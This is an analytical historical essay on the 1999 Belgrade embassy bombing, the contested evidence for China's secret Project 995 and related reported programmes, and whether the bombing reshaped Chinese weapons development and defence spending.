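# The 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing, Project 995 and Chinese technological self-reliance

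## What happened in Belgrade in May 1999, and how did China's leaders read it?

On the night of 7 May 1999, in the seventh week of NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 stealth bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists (Shao Yunhuan of the Xinhua news agency, and Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, a married couple at the newspaper *Guangming Daily*) and injured at least 20 other people. The United States apologised and called the strike a mistake. China's government did not accept this explanation, and its leaders ordered faster work on advanced weapons. Scholars report that this work included a secret programme, Project 995, named after the year and month of the attack. The episode bears on a current dispute over whether American pressure, now in the form of limits on sales of advanced computer chips, makes China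 more determined to build strategic technology at home.

War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade*, a twentieth-anniversary essay by the US Army officer Tom Fox, treats the bomber, the bombs, the casualties and the protests that followed as close to indisputable, and nearly everything else as open to interpretation. Washington said it meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 440 metres from the embassy (US officials at the time put the distance at some 300 metres). The CIA chose the target, and the B-2s flew under US European Command alone, outside NATO's joint command, though most accounts call the strike NATO's. Beijing blamed both the United States and NATO from the start. The United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest Over Attack* (1999) records the emergency session that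 China obtained before dawn on 8 May, New York time, at which its representative, Qin Huasun, accused a NATO "led by the United States" of a flagrant attack with three missiles.

### The American explanation

The first American explanations gave little detail. Cohen and Tenet (1999), the defence secretary and CIA director, called the bombing an error within a day in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, and on 10 May William Cohen blamed an outdated map. A proper account came only on 17 June, when the under secretary of state read *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) to the Chinese government. It set out three failures: a bad method for finding the target, databases with the wrong address for the embassy, and reviews that caught neither mistake. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999) told a House committee much the same on 22 July,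 with more detail about the CIA.

In March the military command was looking for more targets, and CIA officers began to consider the arms agency. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington tried to derive them from two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of the maps marked the agency or showed the embassy at the site it had occupied since 1996. The officer chose three labelled buildings about a mile to the east, two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, then drew parallel lines from their known addresses to Bulevar Umetnosti and transferred the house numbers along those lines.

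Soldiers learn this technique, called "intersection and resection", to locate distant points in the field. It works for street addresses only if parallel streets have the same numbers in the same order, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Several of these assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade. The building the officer chose, on a small side street, was the Chinese embassy.

No later reviewer asked how the officer had found the building. Tenet said CIA officials reviewed the nomination at three meetings without discussing the method, and the package went forward with no warning that the location was approximate. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told the same hearing that Pentagon reviewers asked whether a target was legitimate and how to limit the damage around it, but did not normally ask whether the coordinates were right. In this case they did consider the surroundings,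 and set the attack for midnight partly because a sports facility was nearby.

The no-strike lists, which name the embassies, hospitals and places of worship that pilots must not hit, should still have stopped the raid. They failed because all the databases behind them placed the embassy at its old address, some four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, the phone book listed it, and one US report from 1997 gave the correct address, but nobody had entered that address in the databases. The databases were not independent of one another, so reviewers found the same outdated address in each. Pickering conceded that European Command's check was circular. Its staff had compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that mapping analysts had put into the database.

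One officer had doubts. He had come across the nomination by chance, outside his normal duties, and remembered that the arms agency stood a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples to tell them. He then left for two days of training, and when he returned on the afternoon of 7 May he found the building on that night's target list. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the bomber was already on its way. Recollections of that call differ, but the officers in Naples said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target. According to Tenet, nobody involved suspected that it was an embassy.

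The American accounts of the review in Washington seem to conflict. Pickering told the Chinese that the Pentagon had given the package an additional review and found nothing new. Five weeks later, Hamre told Congress that the review that should have taken place in Washington did not. He may have meant only that nobody rechecked the location, but a suspicious reader in Beijing had reason to notice the discrepancy. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

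The explanation is detailed, and much of it embarrassed the people who gave it, which makes it more credible. But it is still hard to believe, because US and allied aircraft attacked more than 900 targets in the campaign, and the only one the CIA nominated turned out to be the embassy of a nuclear power.

### The claim that the strike was deliberate

On 17 October 1999 the British Sunday newspaper *The Observer* and the Danish daily *Politiken* published a joint investigation which concluded that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose. They reported that NATO had found the embassy relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army and had moved it from the list of prohibited targets to the list of permitted ones. A NATO flight controller in Naples told the reporters that the alliance's map of places not to hit showed the embassy in its correct location. In a second article in November,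 *The Observer* added that non-American staff had checked NATO's target computer on 8 May and found the correct coordinates for the embassy. This article said the embassy had relayed signals for the Serb paramilitary leader Željko Ražnatović, known as Arkan, rather than the Yugoslav army.

The Diplomat's *25 Years Later* leans towards this version. It repeats a boast attributed to an American colonel at NATO's air operations centre in Italy that the bombs "took out the exact room we wanted", meaning the military attaché's office. It also lists other proposed motives, namely that Chinese intelligence may have been using the embassy to study NATO cruise missiles, or to store wreckage from an American F-117 stealth aircraft that Yugoslav forces had shot down in March.

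Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, called the story "balderdash", and Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, said he knew of "not a single shred of evidence" for it. China's ambassador in Belgrade, Pan Zhanlin, denied that Yugoslav forces had used the embassy for broadcasts.

The newspapers' case is weakly sourced, because nearly all the witnesses were anonymous. Fairness & Accuracy in Reporting, an American media-criticism group, replied that serving officers would have risked a court martial by giving their names. That is a good reason for anonymity, but outsiders still have nobody to question. The one prominent named source, the Belgrade academic Dusan Janjic, said the Chinese military attaché had told him the embassy was tracking cruise missiles. If true, that supplies only a motive, since Janjic did not know how the Americans picked their targets. The computer check is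 also inconclusive, because a search made the day after the strike cannot by itself establish what the computer held the day before. *The New York Times* investigated too, and reported in April 2000 that it had found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate. Amnesty International declined to say whether it was, but pointed out, as War on the Rocks recounts, that the information needed to prevent such a mistake had been widely available to the public. No document or named witness has settled the dispute since.

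### What Beijing believed

Beijing's beliefs about the bombing mattered more for China's weapons programmes than what had actually happened at the CIA, because governments arm against the intentions they attribute to others. The foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told Pickering that China's government and people could not accept that the bombing was a mistake, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. China said it was impossible that the United States had not known where the embassy was. The Independent reported that state television followed with a 15-minute rebuttal of the American findings.

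All of that could have been staged, so evidence of private opinion is worth more. In a 2010 article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, Gregory Moore reported a 2002 survey of 28 Chinese security experts. Sixteen thought the bombing was intentional, and 14 of them did not suspect President Clinton of any part in it. The sample is small, the answers came three years after the bombing, the respondents were advisers rather than leaders, and 12 of them did not say the strike was deliberate. The 14 experts' answers still matter, because someone who believes that part of the American state bombed an embassy without the president's knowledge will take little comfort from his apology, however sincere. Pickering had anticipated this suspicion and told his hosts that investigators had found no "rogue element", but he evidently did not persuade everyone. As late as 2011, after a NATO attack in Pakistan, the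 Chinese general Ma Xiaotian asked American officials whether they had been using the wrong maps again.

Even Chinese planners who accepted the official story had reason to be alarmed. The bomber had flown more than 8,500 kilometres from Missouri and arrived without warning. By The Diplomat's figures, Beijing was only about 2,000 kilometres further from its base. The war already worried China's leaders because NATO was fighting on behalf of a separatist province without UN Security Council approval, and they could imagine the same arguments being applied to Taiwan, Tibet or Xinjiang.

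The leaders' own reaction is clearest from an emergency meeting of the Politburo, the small group at the head of the Communist Party. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist, quotes from the meeting in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025). Jiang Zemin, the party leader and president, said he was "shocked and indignant" and that "the Chinese people cannot be bullied!" If Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai had not led the country to build nuclear weapons and satellites, he said, "I fear we would have been attacked earlier on."

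Jiang assumed in this remark that the bombing was deliberate. He also credited China's safety to strategic technology developed under Mao, when the country was much poorer. He had believed in the importance of such technology before the bombing, which seemed to him to confirm it.

Jiang could act on it because he also chaired the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Accounts of the CMC's weapons orders after the bombing often use the word *shashoujian*, "assassin's mace", the Chinese military's term for a weapon or method that lets a weaker force hurt a stronger one where it is vulnerable.

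### Protest and repair

The public reaction was violent for a few days. From 8 May, student-led crowds of tens of thousands gathered outside American and other NATO missions in Chinese cities. In Beijing they threw rocks at the US embassy and trapped the ambassador, James Sasser, inside. The USC U.S.-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999), the text of American testimony to Congress on 27 May, describes significant damage in Beijing, minor damage in Guangzhou and Shanghai, and the burning of the consul general's residence in Chengdu. The witness complained that China's state media had withheld news of the American apologies for several crucial days. China also suspended talks on its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO).

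The leadership allowed the protests, within limits. On 9 May the vice president, Hu Jintao, expressed support for the demonstrators on television and warned them against illegal acts. After about four days the government called a halt to the protests, broadcast Clinton's apology and had the police restrain the crowds. Jiang had refused Clinton's telephone calls for a week while the party's top leaders worked out a common position. He took a call on 14 May. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Clinton used it to apologise again and promise a full investigation.

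*An Angle on Nationalism in China Today* reports Zhao's survey of 1,211 students at three elite Beijing universities, conducted about four months after the bombing. Most believed that the strike was deliberate. Zhao, who had expected a different result, nevertheless concluded that the student demonstrations had expressed momentary outrage more than any long-term trend.

In the summer of 1999 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and to the families of the dead. In December it agreed to pay $28 million for the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American diplomatic buildings. In May 2000 the US House of Representatives passed the trade bill that helped open China's way into the WTO. When Albright visited Beijing that June, both governments declared that relations had improved, although China had still not accepted the American explanation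 for the bombing. Thirteen months after the bombing, China's leaders distrusted Washington enough to pursue new weapons, but they were also still pursuing trade.

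## What was Project 995, and how good is the evidence for it?

China has never acknowledged Project 995, and outsiders know of it largely through the work of one scholar of the Chinese arms industry, Tai Ming Cheung. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes the "995 New High Technology Program" as Beijing's strategic response to the embassy bombing, which China's leaders decided posed a grave danger to national security. The top party and state leaders oversaw the programme, and the PLA and the makers of its strategic weapons carried it out urgently. Its purpose was "anti-access, area-denial", which meant keeping US ships and aircraft out of a region or making it too dangerous for them to operate there.

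According to Cheung's history of Chinese technology policy, Project 995 revived a Mao-era approach. Under Mao, China built nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite by concentrating scarce money and scientists on a few projects. Deng Xiaoping put economic growth first and cut the funding sharply. Even the 863 Program, a high-level technology plan named, like Project 995, after a year and month (March 1986), had a very small budget. Project 995 restored central direction and urgency to defence work, but the state no longer limited itself to a few projects.

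### The general's biography

The main documentary support is a biography of General Zhang Wannian, who was a vice chairman of the CMC at the time of the bombing. A writing team compiled it, and the PLA's own publishing house issued it in 2011. Cheung (2017) summarizes its account in *Strengths and Weaknesses of China's Defense Industry and Acquisition System*, a draft conference paper. According to the biography, the CMC held an emergency meeting immediately after the bombing, and one of its main decisions was to speed up the development of *shashoujian* weapons. Jiang Zemin was especially insistent on large projects of this kind and said China should develop whatever the enemy feared most.

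Cheung takes "the enemy" to mean the United States, a safe reading for May 1999. He infers that Jiang wanted asymmetric weapons. For example, a navy that cannot build a fleet of aircraft carriers can try to build missiles that sink an enemy's carriers.

This is good evidence for the meeting and the decision. An army publisher is unlikely to print an account of a CMC meeting that the army objects to, and the writers could probably consult people who had attended. But the book is also a tribute to a general, and it appeared twelve years after the events, in the same year that China first publicised a test flight of its J-20 stealth fighter. By then it was flattering to have been present when the work was ordered, and the writers had good reason to make the decision look prompt and far-sighted.

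Cheung cites the biography for the meeting, the order and Jiang's instruction, but not for the name 995. The army's own press published the biography, and Cheung says China has never officially acknowledged the project, so the book presumably doesn't name it. The biography therefore establishes that the CMC ordered faster work on certain weapons after the bombing, but other sources are needed to show that this work became a programme called 995.

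### Résumés and laboratory lists

The evidence for Project 995 comes from scattered references. Cheung notes that they appear in Chinese media reports, military analysts' writings, scientists' résumés, and the project lists of university laboratories and companies that do defence work. He gives one example, from 2009.

Mentions of Project 995 on scientists' résumés are useful evidence that it existed, because scientists who list it are trying to impress an employer or a funding committee and have no obvious reason to invent a secret programme for foreigners to find. But a résumé entry doesn't show who founded the programme, what it cost or whether the bombing led to it. Some entries could also be mistakes for Project 985, a civilian scheme dating from May 1998 to fund leading universities, which appears on many Chinese academics' résumés.

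Later references to Project 995 do not necessarily add new evidence. *Technology and Innovation in China's Strategy and Global Influence* (Kania 2019) describes a "995 Plan" aimed at American weaknesses. Its supporting note cites Zhang's biography as quoted in an earlier book by Cheung, *Forging China's Military Might*, and misdates the bombing to May 1995, a trivial error. The two books are not independent evidence for the programme, because both rely on the same passage from the biography. Cheung does not always give the programme a central place. *How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise* (Cheung 2018) lists the bombing with the first Gulf War and tensions over Taiwan as threats that pushed China's arms industry to innovate, but does not mention 995 there.

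### What officials said in public

The most reliable evidence is what Chinese officials published under their own names. Bruzdzinski's *Demystifying Shashoujian* collects much of it, gathered in the early 2000s from Chinese and Taiwanese websites and US government translations. In August 1999, three months after the bombing, Jiang called on the armed forces to master "several new shashoujian" as quickly as possible to protect China's sovereignty and security. An official of the party's central policy research unit quoted the remark in the PLA's daily newspaper in February 2001. The same newspaper reported that Fu Quanyou, the chief of the general staff, told military delegates to China's parliament in March 2000 that they must develop such weapons without delay.

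A similar remark attributed to Jiang in May 1999, directly after the bombing, has weaker support. Bruzdzinski cites two magazine articles for it. One appeared in March 2001, nearly two years later. The other is dated 16 March 1999, seven weeks before the bombing, so it cannot report what Jiang said afterwards.

The public statements prove that China's leaders wanted *shashoujian* weapons soon, but not that a single programme existed to supply them, partly because the term is so broad. US government translators had translated it in at least 15 ways since 1996, including "trump card weapons", "magic weapon" and "silver bullets". Chinese officers also used it for other countries' weapons. In April 1998 a writer in the PLA's newspaper called the B-2, the type of bomber that would hit the embassy a year later, one of America's *shashoujian*.

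One Chinese military newspaper came closer to describing a programme. According to its mid-2002 article, cited by Bruzdzinski, the CMC and the PLA's four general departments had approved "several projects for shashoujian weapons". Some of the weapons were reportedly already in service, while others had final designs and would soon go to the missile force. The article confirms that the high command had approved such projects, but it does not give a code number or link them to Belgrade.

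### Which weapons belonged to it

Cheung says the programme started numerous weapons projects, ranging from anti-ship ballistic missiles and hypersonic systems to anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. He cites four pages of his own 2022 book, *Innovate to Dominate*. He is the leading specialist, so his claim carries authority, but he does not quote a Chinese document that assigns these four types of weapon to the programme.

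He also names types of weapon, not particular models. Cheung's conference paper discusses the J-20, a stealth fighter of about the right age to have been part of 995, and an anti-ship ballistic missile as examples of China's accelerated methods of buying arms, but it does not assign either to the programme. His two accounts also do not fully agree on what the programme did. In 2025 he wrote that it started new projects, but the order in Zhang's biography was to accelerate development, which suggests that some of the work was already under way.

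The programme's budget, full list of projects and end date, if it has ended, are unknown. Cheung classes it as a medium-term development plan, but its formal start is also unclear. The emergency meeting took place in May 1999, while Cheung writes in his later report that the programme was established at the beginning of the twenty-first century.

### The reports of Projects 998, 126 and 122

Before 995 appeared in Western scholarship, the Hong Kong press had reported a project with a different number. In June 2000 the newspaper *Tai Yang Pao* ran an article in which Wen Jen promised to reveal the secrets of Beijing's "998 State Security Project". According to Bruzdzinski, an enlarged session of the Politburo adopted the project in early August 1999 at Beidaihe, the seaside resort where China's leaders gather in summer. Under the project, the PLA was to speed up the research, development and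 installation of new weapons to resist American "hegemonism". Jiang and Hu Jintao reportedly sat on its leading group, with senior generals and the head of the state commission for the defence industry.

Project 995 reportedly covered foreign policy and nuclear policy as well as new weapons. China would develop ship-launched missiles and cruise missiles, and equip its troops with laser weapons ahead of schedule. It would also stop discussing arms proliferation with the United States, revise its policy of not being the first to use nuclear weapons, and reconsider its refusal to form alliances.

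This account warrants caution. In his endnotes, Bruzdzinski appears to attribute the details to the official's February 2001 article in the PLA's newspaper, but a secret resolution on nuclear policy is unlikely to have appeared there. Wen Jen's article is the more likely source. Bruzdzinski also treats the official's article as verifying the plan, but the passage he quotes confirms only that Jiang wanted new weapons. The most dramatic prediction did not come true, since China kept no first use as its declared nuclear policy. The leaders did meet at Beidaihe that August, but they reaffirmed that economic growth was the priority.

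Wen Jen reported two more projects in the same newspaper. The 126 Program took its number from 26 January and followed a national conference on the defence industry in January 2000. Its six large projects were to run for 12 to 15 years and covered aerospace, electronics, strategic defence, "deep-level counterattack", lasers and materials. They were divided into 36 smaller projects. The 122 Project, named after 2 December, was a decision to build new nuclear and high-technology strategic weapons. Jiang is said to have announced the decision in December 2000. Wen Jen did not use the word *shashoujian* in either report.

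| Reported programme | Reported decision | Main contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 995 | Emergency CMC meeting, May 1999 | Faster work on *shashoujian* weapons | Zhang's biography for the decision; résumés, laboratory lists and Chinese media for the name |
| 998 | Politburo session, August 1999 | New weapons, plus changes to nuclear and foreign policy | *Tai Yang Pao*, June 2000 |
| 126 | Approved by Jiang after a conference in January 2000 | Six technology projects over 12 to 15 years | *Tai Yang Pao*, March 2000 |
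| 122 | Announced by Jiang in December 2000 | New nuclear and other strategic weapons | *Tai Yang Pao*, December 2000 |

The last three rows depend mainly on leaks published under one byline in one newspaper. Hong Kong reporters sometimes had real sources in Beijing, but those sources could have been boasting, passing on gossip or trying to frighten Taiwan. Bruzdzinski thought the leadership had "probably" established 998, but he warned that public talk of *shashoujian* weapons did not prove that a secret programme existed, and that nobody could prove that there wasn't one.

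Fisher's *The PLA's High-Tech Future*, a 2001 article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, repeats another story from the Hong Kong press. On New Year's Eve 1999, Jiang supposedly urged an enlarged meeting of the CMC to give him "Assassins' Maces" that would bring victory over Taiwan. Some American officials took the report seriously. If it is accurate, Jiang was still demanding the weapons seven months after the bombing, but in this version he wanted them for a war over Taiwan, not because of the attack in Belgrade.

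### The memo of August 2000

On 5 August 2000 the *Hong Kong iMail* reported another leak, a secret memo from Jiang to senior officers. In Bruzdzinski's account, Jiang turned down the PLA's requests for large budget increases and ordered the development of *shashoujian* weapons instead. He reportedly wrote that China's resources were limited and should go first to "areas of strategically vital importance".

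Bruzdzinski thinks a second leak, to another Hong Kong newspaper that November, validates the memo. But the second report was about preparing for a conflict over Taiwan, and a second leak is weak confirmation of the first. He also says that the memo followed a US government statement calling China a "strategic competitor", but in August 2000 that was the language of George W. Bush, who was still a candidate for president.

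The memo is nevertheless easier to believe than the report on 998. Someone trying to alarm Taipei or Washington would have had little reason to invent a refusal to give the army more money. The refusal also fits the decision at Beidaihe a year earlier to keep putting economic growth first. If the memo is genuine, Jiang was still telling his generals to choose among weapons fifteen months after the bombing, which qualifies Cheung's claim that the new programme freed China from having to do so.

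### One programme or several?

The case for treating 995 and 998 as a single effort depends mostly on timing. The CMC could have given the order in May, the Politburo could have made it a formal resolution in August, and officials could have divided the work into projects by the following January. Each stage might have had its own number. Bruzdzinski says the reported leaders of 998 and 126 were very similar. That would be expected of a single effort, but also of any two secret programmes in a country where a few people control all such work.

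However, Bruzdzinski's account of 998 does not mention 995, and Cheung's account of 995 does not mention 998. As reported, 998 was a national security strategy that included weapons, while 995 was a weapons programme. The report on 126 called it China's second national programme for developing military equipment, after the 863 Program. That is hard to reconcile with a programme founded in 1999, unless 126 was part of that programme or the reporter had not heard of it.

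Another possibility is that 998 is partly rumour. A reporter could have heard real talk in Beijing of a weapons drive after the Belgrade bombing, attached the wrong number to it and added policy changes that were only proposals. The available evidence rules out none of these explanations. Bruzdzinski could not even establish whether 998, 126 and 122 were connected to each other.

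## Did the bombing change China's weapons plans or speed them up?

The bombing redirected China's work on cyberattack and perhaps on anti-satellite weapons. But China had chosen its conventional missiles more than three years earlier, and had begun trying to modernise the PLA even before that. The dispute is over how much of what followed would have happened anyway.

### The case for a turning point

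Fiona Cunningham makes the fullest argument that the Belgrade bombing changed China's plans. She starts from a problem common to nuclear-armed states, which is how to put military pressure on one another without starting a nuclear war. In the 1990s, China was likely to face this problem in a war over Taiwan in which the United States intervened. Russia and Pakistan deal with it by threatening to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States by keeping conventional forces strong enough to win outright. Neither method suited China, because its leaders doubted that anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war with the United States, and conventional forces able to defeat the Americans would take decades to build.

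In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham calls China's alternative "strategic substitution". China prepared to attack with "information-age weapons", her term for precise conventional missiles, offensive cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons. These non-nuclear attacks could badly hurt an enemy and push a war towards the nuclear threshold, while China kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The enemy would then have to accept the damage or be the first to use nuclear weapons.

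Cunningham's theory also predicts that leaders will want such weapons after a crisis shows them that, in the next dispute with the same adversary, they would have to make humiliating concessions or fight a war they would probably lose. She calls this a "leverage deficit". Leaders who discover one look for a remedy that is quick to build and credible as a threat. Without such a crisis, they carry on with existing plans. The theory therefore fails for any weapon that China was already pursuing at the same pace before the crisis.

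Cunningham identifies two such crises, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and the Belgrade bombing. In 1999 Jiang told the PLA to search urgently for more leverage. Zhang Wannian passed the instruction on, and Fu Quanyou told officers that they needed a way to beat a stronger enemy. Small groups within the PLA studied the Kosovo war, compared the options and drew up recommendations, which eventually reached Jiang. Senior figures had already narrowed the choice. Zhu Guangya, a nuclear scientist who advised the PLA on weapons, doubted that threats to use nuclear weapons first would work against a nuclear power, and Zhang warned that China was short of money and conventional strength.

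In this account, Jiang had no firm view about which weapons to acquire. He demanded a remedy, the PLA proposed one and he approved it. Cunningham said in an interview with The Wire China that Jiang told an enlarged meeting of the CMC in 2002 that China would rely on multiple means of strategic deterrence.

She worked mainly from memoirs, chronologies of leaders' lives, speeches and PLA teaching materials, and interviewed more than 50 Chinese experts. These sources are much better evidence than the Hong Kong leaks, although official memoirs and chronologies tend to make decisions look orderly. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she said Chinese experts had debated nuclear policy in 1999. One of the leaks, that Beijing would revise its no-first-use policy, may have come from a reporter who heard about this debate and mistook it for a decision.

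### Missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons

China's conventional missile force grew partly out of a failed effort to export missiles. In the 1980s the arms industry, short of money, developed short-range ballistic missiles to sell in the Middle East, but the United States pressed China not to export them. The PLA's missile force then had only nuclear weapons and feared it would have no role in smaller wars, so it took over the new missiles.

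China fired some of these missiles near Taiwan in 1995, after the United States gave a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui. China's military leaders concluded that missiles were a good way to deter Taiwan from seeking independence and to keep the Americans out. In December 1995 they decided to build a larger, more accurate, longer-range missile force. Feasibility studies for an anti-ship ballistic missile appeared from 1997, and China greatly expanded its short-range force opposite Taiwan in about 1998 or 1999.

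Cunningham (2022), in *Strategic Substitution*, dates China's turn to information-age weapons to the aftermath of the Belgrade bombing, but by her own chronology the missile decision came before the bombing. Cheung lists anti-ship ballistic missiles among the projects that Project 995 started, but if the feasibility studies for them began in 1997, Project 995 can only have accelerated their development.

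Cyberattack fits the theory much better. Chinese officers had studied "computer virus weapons" since the 1991 Gulf War, but Cunningham told the podcast ChinaTalk that the PLA did not actively pursue them until after the Belgrade bombing. Its leaders then decided that the planned missile force would not be enough. Officers studying the Kosovo war had noticed Serbian militias defacing NATO web pages. The attacks were crude, but they showed that a weak force could quickly and cheaply cause trouble for an advanced one.

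The PLA had studied cyberattack for eight years before it suddenly acted, which suggests that the crisis mattered. But there was also far more to attack in 1999 than in 1991, because the United States had come to depend on networked computers. Cunningham compares Chinese hopes for cyberattack at the time to fear of the Y2K bug, which was then at its height. Many people thought this date error would crash computers at the end of 1999. The PLA might have taken up cyberattack at about this time even without the bombing.

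The date of the anti-satellite decision is the least certain. Cunningham told The Wire China that the PLA chose cyber and anti-satellite weapons as its two quick fixes after Belgrade. In the ChinaTalk interview, she said the anti-satellite decision was difficult to pinpoint, but that Jiang's speeches suggest he made it between late 2000 and late 2002. That is one and a half to three and a half years after the bombing, which is slow for an urgent remedy. The delay also means that other events could have influenced the decision, such as the collision of an American reconnaissance plane with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001. China used a laser to dazzle an American satellite in about 2005 and destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007.

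Cunningham, however, found that the PLA first learned from the Gulf War that it needed military satellites of its own. It began to consider attacking other countries' satellites only in the late 1990s, after the Taiwan Strait crisis. Her work undermines a common belief that the Gulf War taught China to attack satellites.

Cunningham and Cheung describe different responses to Belgrade. Cheung's list for Project 995 includes stealth fighters and hypersonic weapons, which are not central to Cunningham's argument, and omits cyberattack, where her evidence of a change is strongest. The two accounts may cover different parts of one effort, but evidence that Belgrade changed China's cyber plans does not show that it also started the J-20 stealth fighter.

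### The case for continuity

The PLA had been trying to catch up with the United States since the Gulf War, when American stealth aircraft and guided bombs destroyed targets in Iraq with a precision that no other country could match. In 1993 China adopted a new strategy of preparing for "local wars under high-technology conditions". Cunningham, following the political scientist Taylor Fravel, attributes the strategy to China's observation of American operations, not to a direct American threat. *Shashoujian* weapons, mostly missiles, were already prominent in the five-year defence plan that China began between the two rounds of the Taiwan Strait crisis.

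China had also begun to reform the way it bought weapons. Until 1998, PLA officers shared the job with a state commission that represented the arms makers. The two sides fought constantly, because the army wanted weapons that worked, on time and at a reasonable price, while the manufacturers faced little competition and so had little need to provide them. In 1998 the PLA set up the General Armament Department, which took over most of the responsibility for procurement. According to Cheung, the industry resisted, and the department established its control only gradually. The reform's effects would therefore have appeared in the years after the bombing, when observers could easily credit them to Project 995.

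Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who co-hosted the ChinaTalk interview, suspected that some other incident would have had the same effect. China was growing richer, and the United States kept demonstrating its military superiority. Cunningham replied that politics determines what a country does beyond ordinary modernisation. She suggested that without the crises, China might have built up its conventional forces but not the weapons it designed to coerce the United States.

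In 1999, the effect of the political crisis is hard to separate from the effect of seeing American military power demonstrated. Kania (2025), in *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a review with the same title as Cunningham's book, points out that both of Cunningham's political crises were also striking displays of that power. The PLA's study groups examined the whole Kosovo war, and they could have learned most of the same lessons if the embassy had not been hit. The bombing added a personal order from Jiang, who was angry and wanted results. He asked for weapons that would make American intervention too dangerous, particularly in a war over Taiwan, a goal China had been working towards since 1995.

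### The defence budget before and after

If the bombing caused a general surge in military effort, some of it should appear in China's defence budget. The legislature approves the budget each March and the bombing took place in May 1999, so the 2000 budget was the first that could fully reflect any surge. The totals below come from the Chinese government's defence white papers and statistical yearbooks.

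| Year | Official defence spending (billion yuan) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 72.0 | |
| 1997 | 81.3 | 13% |
| 1998 | 93.5 | 15% |
| 1999 | 107.6 | 15% |
| 2000 | 120.8 | 12% |
| 2001 | 144.2 | 19% |
| 2002 | 170.8 | 18% |

Spending grew by an average of 14.3 per cent a year from 1996 to 1999, and by 16.6 per cent a year from 1999 to 2002. At the earlier rate it would have reached about 161 billion yuan in 2002. The actual figure was about 10 billion yuan, or 6 per cent, higher (about $1.2 billion at the time).

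The acceleration did not come until 2001. Growth in 2000, the first year after the bombing, was the slowest in the table. By 2001 Taiwan had elected a president, Chen Shui-bian, whose party favoured independence. The government was also compensating the PLA for the businesses Jiang had ordered it to give up in 1998, and attributed much of the growth in spending to better pay and benefits for soldiers. The jump also fits poorly with the leaked memo of August 2000, in which Jiang supposedly refused the PLA's requests for large increases, so either he changed his mind within months or the memo is less reliable than it looks.

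These figures are evidence against a general surge in military spending right after the bombing, but they can't show whether a secret weapons programme grew. The official budget left out purchases of foreign arms and some military research, so money for Project 995 might not have appeared in it. Jiang could also have paid for *shashoujian* weapons by buying fewer tanks, which would have left the total unchanged.

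### Buying and copying

China's arms makers continued to rely on foreign technology after the bombing. In *The Role of Technology Transfers in China’s Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) examined why the industry recovered so strongly from the late 1990s onward. They considered reform, funding, leaders' attention and a worsening threat, but concluded that foreign technology and China's growing ability to absorb it mattered most. Cheung is also the main authority on Project 995, so his ranking of foreign technology above the threat deserves particular weight.

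Chinese planners describe absorption as a sequence in which a company brings in a foreign product, studies it, learns to make it, and then produces an improved version that it can call Chinese. China's aviation industry was bad at this for decades. In 1975 it bought a licence to make the Spey, a British jet engine from the 1960s, but agreed to assemble only ten because it believed engineers could copy the engine by taking a few samples apart. They learned little about how to manufacture it, and a Chinese version took nearly thirty years. Britain took part in the NATO air campaign that hit the Chinese embassy in 1999, but in 2001 Rolls-Royce sold China another 90 reconditioned Speys for its JH-7 combat aircraft.

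The method worked better with Russian fighters. In 1995 China signed an agreement to assemble, and eventually manufacture, the Su-27. The factory in Shenyang built about 100 of them between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. During talks on a second batch, the Russians discovered that the Chinese had secretly been copying the aircraft as the J-11B. China replied that better electronics, composite materials and new weapons made it a different plane. Its engineers also derived the J-15 from a Su-33 prototype acquired from Ukraine, and apparently the J-16 from the Su-30. Much of the original design of another fighter, the J-10, came from Israel's Lavi project. Engines remained the industry's greatest weakness, and China bought large numbers from Russia for its new fighters.

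The anti-ship ballistic missile, the weapon people most often cite as China's answer to American carriers, belongs to the DF-21 family. Cheung and colleagues report that this family owes much of its early design to the American Pershing II. They still treat the anti-ship version as a real innovation because Chinese engineers combined existing technologies in a new way.

China's arms imports peaked after the bombing. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute ranked China as the world's largest arms importer from 2003 to 2007, with 12 per cent of the total. Cheung and colleagues cite the Chinese economist Hu Angang, who argues that joining the WTO in 2001 greatly increased China's ability to import and adapt foreign technology. The leaders who ordered new weapons after the bombing had also kept the WTO negotiations alive, and that decision probably helped the weapons programmes.

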